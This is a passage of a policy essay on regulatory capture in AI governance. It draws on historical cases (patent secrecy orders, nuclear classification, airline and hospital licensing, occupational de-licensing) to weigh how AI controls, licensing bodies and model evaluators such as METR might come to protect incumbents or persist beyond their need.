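Another reply is that a danger can be real even if some companies would profit from rules to prevent it. People with no AI products to sell have often asked for stricter rules than the companies did. In 2024, for example, the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it.

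The economist Bruce Yandle explained in a 1983 article, *Bootleggers and Baptists*, how a rule can attract both sincere and self-interested supporters. Baptists wanted the law to close liquor shops on Sundays because they disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers wanted the same law because it removed their legal competition for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for it, which the bootleggers could not have done, and the two groups did not need to meet.

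In Yandle's account, the groups that stand to profit from a rule tend to shape its details. Environmental groups wanted the American clean air law of 1977 to cut sulphur pollution. The law in effect required new coal-fired power stations to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Eastern mines, whose coal was high in sulphur, kept customers they might otherwise have lost to western mines. A limit on emissions would have let each power station choose the cheaper way to meet it.

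The investor Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's theory to AI in 2023 and cast the heads of AI companies as bootleggers. The theory also applies to him, since people can oppose a rule for both principled and commercial reasons, and his own firm invests in start-ups that would profit from light regulation. An AI executive may also have both motives, fearing the technology while holding a fortune in shares of the company that makes it. The theory cannot show which motive is stronger, but it suggests looking for details that help incumbents without adding to safety. For example, Anthropic's proposal asks government and industry to ensure that independent evaluators have enough funding, but its summary includes no offer to pay for a newcomer's first evaluation.

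### What the companies did

OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. The leading developers should have welcomed the bill if they mainly wanted barriers. Anthropic first declined to support it without amendments, then told the governor that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that "we are not certain of this", which the AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* describes as waffling. The governor vetoed the bill. OpenAI had also lobbied in 2022 to keep general-purpose systems like its own out of the strictest category of the EU's AI Act, according to documents that Time magazine published in June 2023, a month after Altman's Senate testimony.

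OpenAI's record therefore fits the worry about weak rules better than the worry about exclusion. It supported licensing before any bill existed, then resisted a binding bill once one was proposed. Anthropic's record is more mixed. It asked regulators for guidance on antitrust and safety cooperation as early as 2023, when it was far smaller than OpenAI, so its interest in the subject did not come from having taken the lead. It supported a power to block releases only later, in 2026. By then it could afford compliance much more easily, but the evidence of danger had also grown. Amodei's explanation for the timing is that rules written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have missed the real risks. Because both changes came before Anthropic's support, the timing doesn't show which one led to it.

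A company's voluntary sacrifices are better evidence of its sincerity than its speeches. Along with the November principles, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, and would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. These measures burden Anthropic and none of its rivals. But in a December 2026 response to the essay, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

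For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how capture happens. The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that put too much weight on some goals. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems governments consider, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. Ten mentioned the influence of industry money on academic research, which would make academics less reliable as an independent check. The interviews can't measure how often capture happens. They also took place before any government had blocked a frontier model, when weak rules were the more obvious risk.

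Most political spending has gone in the same direction. Leading the Future, a campaign group backed by Andreessen's firm and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light, uniform federal rules. In February 2026 Anthropic said it would give $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. These were early figures for the 2026 campaign. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025. Meta spent more than $26 million, though it lobbies on many subjects besides AI.

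The industry's campaign groups spent more than the pro-safety groups, but Transformer, a publication about AI policy, judged in November 2026 that the industry groups had done poorly in the midterm elections and the pro-safety groups had done well. The larger sum also does not prove which direction of capture is more dangerous. The companies that spent against regulation were trying to prevent new rules, as the firm that changes sides in the worked example does before it has paid to comply.

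### Foreign and open-weight rivals

American developers agree much more readily on restricting Chinese competitors. OpenAI urged the US government in March 2025 to consider bans on Chinese-made models, and Amodei's plan for pacing includes "holding the line on export controls". On 8 September 2026, according to The Next Web, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use restrict using it to build competing products.

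Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, saves a follower much of the cost of research. If a leader spends $1 billion developing a model and a rival can use distillation to build one nearly as good for $100 million, an effective ban raises the rival's cost by up to $900 million, far more than any audit fee. The case for a ban resembles the case for patents, since fewer firms will pay for research that others can copy cheaply. There is also a safety argument, because a copied model may acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards. A distilled model can also take less computing to train, which would make it easier to escape a rule based on computing power.

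It is uncertain how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. Reuters reported in November that one American official considered it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. American companies have an interest in the official's explanation because it suggests that their rivals caught up by copying, and that a government could restore the lead by stopping the copying.

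Restrictions on computing power may hurt Chinese developers more. Since 19 November the United States has required licences for advanced chips in overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to that computing power entirely.

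American companies that sell access to closed models gain most clearly from these measures, because several of their Chinese competitors publish open-weight models that anyone can run without paying the developer. American open-weight developers would gain if the restrictions applied only to foreign models, but would lose if a government restricted all open-weight models. Chipmakers lose sales. Many American start-ups build products on free Chinese models and would have to pay an incumbent or use something weaker. If Congress turned the companies' terms on distillation into law, American entrants would face the same ban as Chinese ones.

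The administration that mocked the companies for seeking protection from competitors has therefore helped to protect them from foreign ones. It may have done so purely for national security, and rivalry with China is likely to last whatever the companies want. But these restrictions also have features that make controls last. The beneficiaries agree with each other, many of the losers are foreigners who can't vote, and the authority to act against a foreign threat seldom lapses. Much of the evidence on distillation is also in company logs and intelligence files, so outsiders would struggle to show that a restriction was no longer needed.

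## What security agencies gain from keeping controls

The officials who hold those files have their own reasons to leave a restriction in place. They have to consider what will happen to them if they lift it and turn out to be wrong. Unlike an incumbent developer, a security agency does not profit when an entrant stays out of the market, and it has not paid millions to comply with the rule.

### Who gets the blame

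Suppose an official must decide each year whether to keep a halt on automated AI research, without knowing for certain whether the danger has passed.

| | The danger is still real | The danger has passed |
|---|---|---|
| Official keeps the control | Right. Nothing happens, and the official may get credit for vigilance. | Wrong. Developers and users lose, but few can prove it and nobody blames the official by name. |
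| Official lifts the control | Wrong. If harm follows, investigators find the official's signature. | Right. Many people gain a little, and hardly anyone thanks the official. |

Let p be the probability that the danger is still real, L the cost of lifting a control that was still needed, and K the cost of keeping one that was not. Lifting costs pL on average and keeping costs (1 − p)K, so lifting is the better choice when

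p < K/(K + L).

If wrongly lifting the halt would be 10 times as bad for the country as wrongly keeping it, the official should lift it once p, the probability that lifting it would be wrong, falls below 1/11, or about 9 percent. But if the official would personally suffer 100 times as much from wrongly lifting it as from wrongly keeping it, he or she will wait until p falls below 1/101, or about 1 percent. When p is between 1 and 9 percent, keeping the halt protects the official but is worse for the country. An official who would suffer nothing from wrongly keeping the halt would never lift it while any doubt remained.

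Under American patent law, defence agencies can have a secrecy order placed on an invention, which holds back the patent and forbids the inventor to disclose the idea. The Commissioner of Patents had complained that the military's patent advisory board was recommending too few orders. Lieutenant Colonel Francis Vanderwerker of the US Army agreed, and wrote in 1941 that one patent issued by mistake might do more damage than "the improvident holding of a hundred applications in secrecy". His letter appears in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a report by the House Committee on Government Operations that drew on the board's archived papers. Vanderwerker was weighing harm to the country's defence rather than to his own career, and two months before Pearl Harbor he may have been right.

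A later case shows the worry about blame more clearly. In June 1949 the board received a petition to lift an order on an invention by William Butement and two colleagues that had already been patented abroad. By 1951 the board's members favoured lifting the order by eight votes to one. The army's Ordnance Department still objected, and warned that responsibility for "any repercussions" would fall on whichever agency directed the release. The order lasted until January 1959.

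The board's rules added to the bias toward keeping orders in place. Any one of the army, navy and air force could request an order, but all three had to agree before the Patent Office lifted it. If each service independently agreed to 90 percent of proposed releases, all three would agree to only about 73 percent.

### Access, staff and budget

A control can also give an agency an early look at other people's work. In July 1940 the Navy's chief lawyer said that the new patent board's job, apart from preventing publication, was "to comb the Patent Office for inventions which may be of interest" to the military. In fiscal 1979 the Patent Office received 107,409 applications and showed 4,829 of them to defence agencies, which requested 243 secrecy orders, or about one for every 20 applications they saw.

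Agencies gain a similar benefit from the early access to AI models that developers give voluntarily under the June 2026 executive order. An agency that defends networks or breaks into them would value the extra days of access even if every model proved harmless. If it wanted to guarantee that access, it would have a reason to prefer a compulsory control.

The patent records give little evidence that agencies also defend controls for the money and staff they bring. The Patent Office's secrecy group had about 50 people in 1980. The military board was so short of help in 1950 that its members argued over who should supply a clerk-typist. Reviewing orders took work, which gave the board's officials a different reason to leave them alone. M. O. Hayes, a Navy patent lawyer, told Congress in 1951 that checking 3,000 orders a year would mean ten every working day for engineers who were already overloaded.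 A licensing regime for AI research would need a much larger staff, whose jobs would depend on it, so the budget motive could be stronger there.

### How secrecy hides the case for lifting a control

A secrecy order can remain in force after it is no longer needed because the people who know about the order do not know that the need has ended. In 1963 the Patent Office placed a secrecy order on the Conductron Corporation's patent application for radar-absorbing tiles, which the company made for the F-111 aircraft. The Air Force declassified the tiles in September 1970, partly because the technology had advanced, but the order stayed in force until February 1975. Nobody seems to have gained from the delay, so it looks like neglect.

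The person best placed to argue for lifting a control often lacks the facts to do it. David Pelton Moore had invented an explosive with a rubber binder, and the United Mine Workers were interested in financing its production until a secrecy order in March 1956 ended their interest. The order lasted only about a year, but Moore never learned which agency had asked for it. The military had tested his material years earlier and classified the report, and he waited 19 years to learn that the test had gone well.

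Agencies have given way when inventors appealed secrecy orders or publicized them. Three appeals from inventors reached the Commerce Department between 1958 and 1980, and each time the order was withdrawn before the Secretary ruled. In April 1978 the National Security Agency obtained an order on a cipher device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee. Newspapers across the country reported it, and the order was lifted by mid-June. The agency's director, Admiral B. R. Inman, later called the order a well-meant attempt to hold a line that others had already crossed, made under a system in which "a middle level employee could say no". People who appeal or go to the press probably have better cases than most, so these reversals do not show that the typical order was unjustified.

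Outsiders still cannot judge the typical order. After the 2018 figures came out, the Federation of American Scientists, which campaigns for less government secrecy, noted that the government had not released its current criteria for imposing an order.

### Patent secrecy from 1917 to the present

Congress first authorised secrecy orders in October 1917, but only for use in wartime. In July 1940 it revived the power without that condition and let the Commissioner of Patents withhold a patent for as long as he thought the national interest required. The table gives the number of orders in force since then.

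| Date | Orders in force | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| December 1941 | 727 | The United States had just entered the war |
| December 1944 | 8,293 | Wartime policy was to impose an order in case of doubt |
| December 1945 | 799 | A general release had taken effect |
| July 1951 | 3,435 | The Korean War was under way |
| December 1958 | 6,149 | Truman's emergency had suspended yearly review |
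| September 2016 | 5,680 | Yearly review had applied since 1979 |
| September 2024 | 6,471 | New orders had risen sharply |

The 1945 release is a clear case of an emergency control that mostly ended. The Commissioner and the defence agencies agreed that all orders would lapse on 30 November unless an agency asked to keep particular ones. The release removed 6,575 orders and left about 11 percent in place. The War Production Board, which had sponsored many of them, kept only two, on a jet-type engine and a uranium power generator. Making orders lapse by default may have helped, but Germany and Japan had also surrendered, so officials had much less to fear from a mistake.

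The number was rising again within a year. In September 1949 Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. By October the Defense Department had given permanent secrecy legislation "urgent" priority, because it feared that the wartime law would expire once the United States formally made peace with Germany and Japan. The House passed the bill without debate and the Senate without a recorded vote. Truman signed it on 1 February 1952 as the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951.

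Congress tried to make the orders temporary. Under the Act, an order lasts one year unless the agency behind it decides that the national interest still requires it. Hayes wanted to drop this limit because of the workload, but the patent lawyers' association wanted to keep it. The Act kept the limit but suspended it during any national emergency and for six months afterwards. Truman had declared an emergency in December 1950, and Senator Mathias found it still in force two decades later. The subcommittee's lawyer had assured members that the issue "would not affect us for quite some time to come". Because the emergency continued, the yearly review did not take effect for 27 years.

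The National Emergencies Act ended Truman's emergency in September 1978, and the agencies had until March 1979 to justify each order. They renewed about 3,300. Between 4,100 and 5,100 orders had been in force at any time over the previous twenty years. If that was still true, between a fifth and a third of them ended. The agencies defended most of the orders, but they had evidently been keeping many that they would not defend when they had to justify them.

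Yearly review has not kept the number down since. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which reproduces Patent Office figures, the government imposed 629 orders in fiscal years 2021 to 2024 and rescinded 73. The rescissions come to about 0.3 percent of the orders in force each year, so the renewal rate r is about 0.997, compared with 0.955 for national emergencies. At that rate, the formula gives an average life of more than 300 years. No invention will stay sensitive that long, so the figure is useful only as a sign of how seldom officials now lift an order. The Federation also reported that Gerald Ross applied for a patent on an anti-jamming device for radar in October 1977 and received it in June 2014.

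By law, an order now ends unless someone acts to keep it, as it did in November 1945. Almost nine in ten orders ended this way at the end of the war, but almost none do today, so the default cannot have been the main reason for the earlier release. A yearly deadline does little if the agency that asked for the order also decides whether to renew it and nobody else reviews the file.

The emergency clause also remains in the U.S. Code, under *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*. An emergency declaration now activates only the statutes it names, so the 53 declarations still in force do not automatically suspend the yearly reviews. A future declaration that named this statute probably could suspend them.

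The total overstates the burden on private inventors. Most orders cover inventions developed with government support, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2016). Only 76 of the 674 new orders in fiscal years 2020 to 2024 applied to private inventors. The mildest type, which made up 145 of the 356 new orders in 2024, restricts exports but allows disclosure for legitimate business purposes.

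Defence contractors could profit from an order. A patent then lasted 17 years from the day it was issued, so an order delayed the start of that term while the company went on collecting royalties from licensed users. An official at the wartime petroleum agency warned in 1943 that this was extending patent monopolies. Independent inventors had no licensed users to pay them royalties, and they seldom won compensation. Inventors had brought only 29 claims to the Defense Department since 1945, although the military board had requested more than 41,000 orders since 1940. International Telephone and Telegraph could afford to persist, and in 1961 it received $1 million plus yearly licence fees for a radar invention. The House Committee on Government Operations concluded that the system was "heavily weighted against private inventors" outside the defence world.

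Secrecy over AI methods could divide developers in a similar way. A company with classified contracts could use a secret training method and sell the result to the government, while a start-up that had discovered the same method could not describe it to investors.

### Nuclear secrecy as a model for AI research

Under the Atomic Energy Act, nuclear information is restricted without a secrecy order from the moment somebody creates it, even if that person is a private researcher who has never seen a government document. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Officials have to act to lift the restriction but not to impose it, which strengthens the asymmetry of blame.

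The secrecy rule began in 1946, between the Second World War and the Cold War. In *The Nuclear Ratchet*, Coyne and Hall (2025) use these two crises to extend Higgs's model. The first started the American nuclear programme, and the second followed too soon for the usual retrenchment. AI controls could persist in a similar way if a major hack, a dispute with China and an alarm over automated research came within a few years of each other, and each gave officials a new reason to keep the controls imposed after the previous one. But the United States later cut its nuclear stockpile, which Coyne and Hall also have to explain. They stress that ideology restrained the government, including in its decision not to use nuclear weapons again after 1945. The stockpile therefore fits a one-way ratchet less well than the secrecy rule, which is still in force.

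Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, treat the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying AI research. Under the scheme they analyse, Congress would let certain agencies classify types of research, including work done outside government, and anyone who published it would face penalties like those for leaking other secrets. They call the policy sound but expect trouble in court, because a ban on publishing research would be a "classic prior restraint", a restriction on speech before it happens, which American courts presume to be unconstitutional. The government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. They think courts would more readily accept a requirement that models be approved before release.

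That test could limit how long classification lasted, because an agency that could show an immediate threat in the middle of a crisis might struggle to do so five years later. But a judge can apply the test only if somebody brings a case. By 1980, almost thirty years after the Invention Secrecy Act passed, no court had ruled on whether it violated the right to free speech. An inventor who breaks a secrecy order risks two years in prison, and few people will run that risk to find out whether the order is lawful.

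The comparison with nuclear weapons also has a practical weakness. A bomb needs uranium or plutonium, which a government can guard, and Mark and Scher point out that much of the basic science was public before the Manhattan Project began. They compare chips to fissile material and better algorithms to nuclear science. If that analogy holds, controls on chips would be more effective than secrecy, because researchers can take training methods with them when they change jobs.

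### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

Agencies and incumbents sometimes want different things. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions.

In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).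 The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to HSF Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

The designation concerns the government's suppliers and does not stop anyone from developing AI. It still counts against the simplest version of the capture argument, because an agency used a security power against one of the country's largest developers. In that version, agencies and leading firms defend the same controls for their shared benefit. The majority's reasoning could also apply to Anthropic's rivals, since any developer can influence its own models when it updates them.

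A subtler version of the argument still holds. An agency that can exclude one incumbent can reward another for accepting its terms, so an incumbent might support a control it disliked because opposing the control would leave it worse off.

### The chip rule of November 2026

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers a newer control, the rule on advanced chips in overseas data centres, and decides on the licences. The rule has been in force since 19 November. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, identifies it as an interim final rule, which an agency can put into effect before it has dealt with public comments. An interim final rule normally stays in force until the agency replaces or withdraws it, and the 2018 export-control statute does not expire either.

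The bureau bears little of the rule's cost, which falls on chipmakers, Chinese developers and the data-centre operators that must obtain licences or turn away Chinese customers. The bureau probably also learns a good deal from licence applications about who is renting computing power to whom, and it would lose that information if the rule ended.

Officials could use almost any result to argue for keeping the rule. If Chinese developers fall behind, officials can say that the rule works, and if the developers keep up, officials can say that it needs to be tighter. To avoid this, the bureau would have to state in advance what evidence would lead it to withdraw the rule. In early December, Congress was already considering stricter chip controls as part of the annual defence bill.

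### The agencies' defence

Officials can fairly reply that they know things their critics don't. In October 1945 John Batchelor, at the MIT Radiation Laboratory, recommended continued secrecy for a coating that hid objects from radar. He knew that Germany had tried to make one and had fallen well short, which few people outside the military could have known. The secrecy order lasted until 1959. The caution was probably justified, since the Air Force was still classifying radar-absorbing materials in the 1960s.

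Secrecy may also have slowed the German atomic bomb. Around 1940, physicists in America led by Leo Szilard withheld a finding that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists measured graphite wrongly, rejected it and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Scientists began this secrecy without orders from an agency, because they thought the danger was real.

Some information, such as a workable bomb design from 1950, also stays dangerous for decades. The same may be true of a method that lets AI systems improve themselves without supervision. If releasing that method could cause a catastrophe, L in the formula is so large that even an official with no career to protect would keep the control at a 1 percent risk. Caution is therefore poor evidence of self-interest, and most of what went wrong with patent secrecy looks more like caution and neglect than an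 attempt to gain power.

This argument is less convincing as a reason to let the agencies decide alone. The House Committee found only two occasions, in 1945 and after the National Emergencies Act of 1976, when the defence agencies were forced to reassess all their outstanding orders. Both times they gave up restrictions that they had been renewing or leaving in place despite having the relevant information all along.

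## How licensing bodies come to protect the firms they license

One way to take such decisions away from the defence agencies is to create a separate body that only licenses developers. Such a body can start out independent of the industry and end up protecting it without anyone taking a bribe.

A licensing body has to hire people who understand the technology, and most of them work for the firms it will license. It also has to write standards, and its staff can study only what those firms already do. A newcomer with a different method must then prove that it is equally safe, while the incumbents can carry on as before. The staff get to know the licensees, who attend hearings, answer letters and sue when they lose. Like a security official, the body will also take the blame if a firm it licensed causes harm, but not if a good firm never opens.

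### Forty years without a new major airline

From 1938, an American airline needed a certificate from the Civil Aeronautics Board, or its short-lived predecessor, before it could fly a scheduled route between states. The sixteen large airlines got certificates because they were already flying. Anyone else had to show that "public convenience and necessity" required the new service, and the existing airlines could argue at the hearing that it did not.

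A Senate subcommittee chaired by Edward Kennedy investigated the board in the mid-1970s and found that between 1950 and 1974 it had received 79 applications from companies that wanted to enter scheduled domestic service, and had granted none. The board never decided some of the applications on their merits. World Airways, a charter company, applied in 1967 to fly coast to coast at low fares. The board did not act on the application for about six years, then dismissed it because the information in it was out of date. The board did license sixteen regional airlines after the Second World War, but mainly to serve smaller towns, and by 1978 mergers had reduced them to about ten.

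The board had no power over flights within a single state, so investigators could compare its fares with those of airlines it did not regulate. In the mid-1970s a flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, 338 miles, cost $18.75. A flight from Boston to Washington, 399 miles, cost $41.67, almost twice as much per mile. California's good weather and heavy traffic explain some of the gap, but its airlines also fitted more seats into each aircraft and filled more of them. The economists Steven Morrison and Clifford Winston later estimated that deregulation made fares about 22 percent lower than they would have been under the board's rules.

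The protected airlines were not especially profitable. They could not compete on price, so they competed by flying more often and serving better meals, and many of their seats were empty. In 1971 the board let American, TWA and United agree to run fewer flights on some cross-country routes, which antitrust law would otherwise have forbidden. An AI licensing body could face a similar request from developers who wanted to agree to slow development.

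The board's last years suggest that capture can be reversed. The economist Alfred Kahn became chairman in 1977, approved discounts and new routes, and supported the bill that would abolish his agency. Most of the large airlines opposed the bill, although United, the largest, did not. Congress passed it in October 1978, and the board closed at the end of 1984. Congress could open the market without touching the safety rules because a different agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, was responsible for safety. Reformers would lack that advantage with AI, because a licence to run automated AI research would be both a safety rule and a limit on entry.

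### Hospital permits after Congress changed its mind

A certificate-of-need law requires hospitals to get the state's permission before they build, expand or buy expensive equipment. New York passed the first in 1964. Insurers at the time largely paid hospitals whatever they spent, so lawmakers feared that unneeded beds would raise everyone's bills. In 1974 Congress threatened to withhold federal health money from states without such a law, and by the early 1980s every state except Louisiana had adopted one. Federal insurance then moved to fixed payments for each type of case, which weakened the original argument for these laws. Congress repealed its requirement, effective in 1987.

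Most states kept their laws anyway. In 2024 the National Conference of State Legislatures counted programmes in 35 states and the District of Columbia. Other counts differ by a few because some states now review only nursing homes or ambulance services. The total also does not reflect the laws South Carolina passed in 2023 and Tennessee passed in 2024 to phase out most of their requirements.

The evidence on lobbying is suggestive. In a 1980 law review article, Sallyanne Payton and Rhoda Powsner traced much of the original campaign for these laws to large hospitals and the Blue Cross insurers. In 2017 Thomas Stratmann and Steven Monaghan examined permit decisions in Georgia, Michigan and Virginia and linked political contributions to success in getting permits. Neither study proves that lobbying kept the laws in place after 1987, since the first concerns why states adopted them and the second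 concerns who got permits. But hospital associations have campaigned openly against repeal, arguing that a protected hospital can use its profits from surgery to fund emergency care and treat patients who cannot pay. In 2014 Stratmann and Jacob Russ looked for extra charity care in states with these laws and did not find it.

In 2023 North Carolina's legislature got round the opposition by loosening the permit rules in the same act that expanded Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. The expansion gave hospitals far more paying patients. Munger's objection to buying out the holders of a privilege was that they cannot trust a promise of future payment, but the hospitals did not have to rely on one because their compensation was in the same law.

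### How often states abolish a licence

Airlines and hospitals are famous cases and may be unusual. In *The de-licensing of occupations in the United States*, Thornton and Timmons (2015) looked for every occupation that an American state had stopped licensing over about forty years, and found eight.

| Occupation and state | Year licensing ended | How it ended | Attempts to restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
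| Naturopaths, Virginia | 1972 | State dropped it, with four licence-holders left | Bill in 2011 failed |
| Private investigators, Colorado | 1977 | State supreme court | Several bills; voluntary licence in 2011 |
| Watchmakers, Wisconsin | 1979 | State abolished the board | None reported |
| Funeral directors, Colorado | 1981 | Legislature, after reviews | Frequent |
| Barbers, Alabama | 1983 | State dropped it | Licensed again in 2013 |
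| Watchmakers, Minnesota | 1983 | Repeal, with fewer than 100 left | None reported |
| Egg candlers, Colorado | 1994 | Legislature, after a review | None |
| Interior designers, Alabama | 2004 | State courts | None reported |

Courts ended two of the eight licences. Most of the others covered trades with few members left, such as the egg candlers, who held eggs up to a light to check their quality. Alabama's barbers and Colorado's funeral directors are therefore the clearest cases of a state choosing to stop licensing an occupation still in ordinary demand, and both faced campaigns to bring the licence back.

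For a rough base rate, suppose each state licensed 50 occupations throughout the period, giving 2,500 licences and 100,000 licence-years. Eight endings would then mean that about one licence in 12,500 ended each year, so r would be above 0.9999, compared with 0.997 for patent secrecy orders. The two figures measure slightly different things, because most licensing laws continue without any yearly decision. The search may also have missed some repeals. States have probably ended licensing requirements more often since 2015. In Florida, for example, a bill to deregulate 14 occupations failed in 2011, but the state ended several licensing requirements in 2020, including the one for hair braiders.

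Thornton and Timmons mainly blame lobbying by professional associations for the persistence of licensing, and add two reasons that would also apply to a body funded by AI developers. First, licence fees usually cover a board's costs and sometimes leave a surplus, so abolishing the board can cost the state money. Critics of an Indiana bill said it would lose the state more than $1 million in fees. Second, they draw on the economist William White's point that a new licence normally exempts people already in the trade, so their earnings rise only slowly, as colleagues retire and fewer newcomers replace them. Repeal lets competitors in at once, so licence holders stand to lose more immediately than they gained when the licence began.

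Outside reviews have seldom stopped states from licensing an occupation. Hawaii's auditor recommended at least three times that the state stop regulating barbers and beauty workers, and the legislature voted each time to continue. Colorado's reviewers had more success opposing licences for funeral directors, but in 2024 the state passed a new licensing law after investigators had found about 190 decaying bodies at a funeral home in Penrose. Public demand for oversight explains that decision better than lobbying does, and it is why some licences survive or return.

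### A licensing body for frontier AI

An agency that licensed frontier developers would have perhaps half a dozen licensees. If they funded it through equal fees, suspending one licence would cost it a sixth of its income. It would also struggle to hire experts from outside the industry, since AI companies can outbid a public employer for the few people who know how the newest models work. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, points out that researchers can buy a car or a medical device and take it apart, but academic and public laboratories cannot reproduce the largest AI models. Most of what governments know about these systems is what the companies have chosen to tell them.

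Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, argues that AI safety has "enormous potential" for capture. Dickinson summarises his reasons as rapid innovation, the gap between what firms and regulators know, and the concentration of resources. Each makes the others worse. Rapid innovation forces the agency to keep rewriting its rules, the knowledge gap means it needs the firms' help to do so, and concentration means the same few firms help every time. Metcalf reserves the word "capture" for the powerful using regulation to enrich themselves unjustly.

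One answer is that the same conditions let companies prevent regulation altogether. The experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* worried most about this, and the paper recommends technical expertise inside government and funding that does not come from industry. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, offers supporting evidence. The lab searched 100 articles published around the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits, and found 249 instances of what it calls corporate capture. It chose periods when lobbying was likely to be intense, so the count does not show how common capture is in general. On this view, leaving AI unregulated would only preserve the ignorance that Metcalf fears, because no official would have the right to question developers.

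The answer works well for the knowledge gap, which a government can narrow by spending money, but less well for concentration. Even an expert agency would have only half a dozen licensees, and a refused applicant would have trouble challenging the decision. To explain why a newcomer's safeguards fell short, the agency might have to describe the incumbents' safeguards, which are trade secrets and possibly dangerous to publish.

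Banking regulators have a partial remedy for relying on firms' own expertise. They let large banks use internal models to calculate how risky their assets are, and some banks chose assumptions that made the assets look safe. Regulators then set a floor, so a bank's own calculation can no longer bring the total below 72.5 percent of the standard method's result. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes similar standard tables for AI. It also warns of the opposite danger, that a regulator with this much power could use safety reporting for surveillance or punish developers who fall out of political favour. A public, fixed method would limit that too, because it would give officials less room to treat similar firms differently.

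### Evaluators and auditors

A lasting regime would also create work for the people who test models and audit developers. If six developers each had to spend $20 million a year on evaluation, evaluators would together receive $120 million a year, which they would lose if the requirement were repealed. They would therefore have a reason to want it made permanent. Evaluators who depend on a developer for fees or access also have a reason to avoid findings that would hurt it.

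The argument over this in 2026 centred on METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and that Amodei named in his September essay as a possible embedded evaluator. The blogger Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it could not be. METR had itself disclosed "strong social ties" between some of its staff and employees of AI companies. It had about 35 employees, against thousands at Anthropic. It refused cash from developers but accepted free use of the models they sell. Anthropic could end the arrangement at any time. Gyges traced $10 million of METR's funding through a programme at the RAND Corporation to Coefficient Giving, a foundation whose main donors have invested in Anthropic, but conceded that there was no proof anyone had meant the money for METR.

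Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives also thought the existing evaluators were too close to the companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the attack on Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that he joined after the investigation had ended and that METR takes no funding from frontier developers. AI companies and safety officials added that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at a frontier developer are well placed to judge its models. METR has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose the conflicts it cannot remove. Its head, Elizabeth Barnes, has written that it is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". For example, it is willing to accept donations from employees of AI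 companies, though not from senior decision-makers, and wants these donations to stay below half of its funding.

In October Anthropic announced employee-like access for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the company could require the team to redact sensitive findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research, which is the question an emergency control would depend on. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That may be a good reason, since spreading such methods is part of the danger, but readers still have to trust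 METR's judgement, which the critics decline to do.

Evaluators have tried to set rules for themselves through the AI Evaluator Forum, which has twelve member organisations. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes how many of them share funders and staff with the industry. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the forum's standard for independence, whose checklist covers concurrent work for the developer but not recent jobs or pending offers. One evaluator on the Anthropic assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job, which METR disclosed, but the correct checklist entry was still "No". The journal PNAS, however, counts any competing interest from the previous 48 months.

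None of this establishes that METR softened a finding, and an evaluator that wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to have announced that the company had withheld most of the best evidence. The critics have a stronger argument about authority, because Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank cannot remove its government supervisor.

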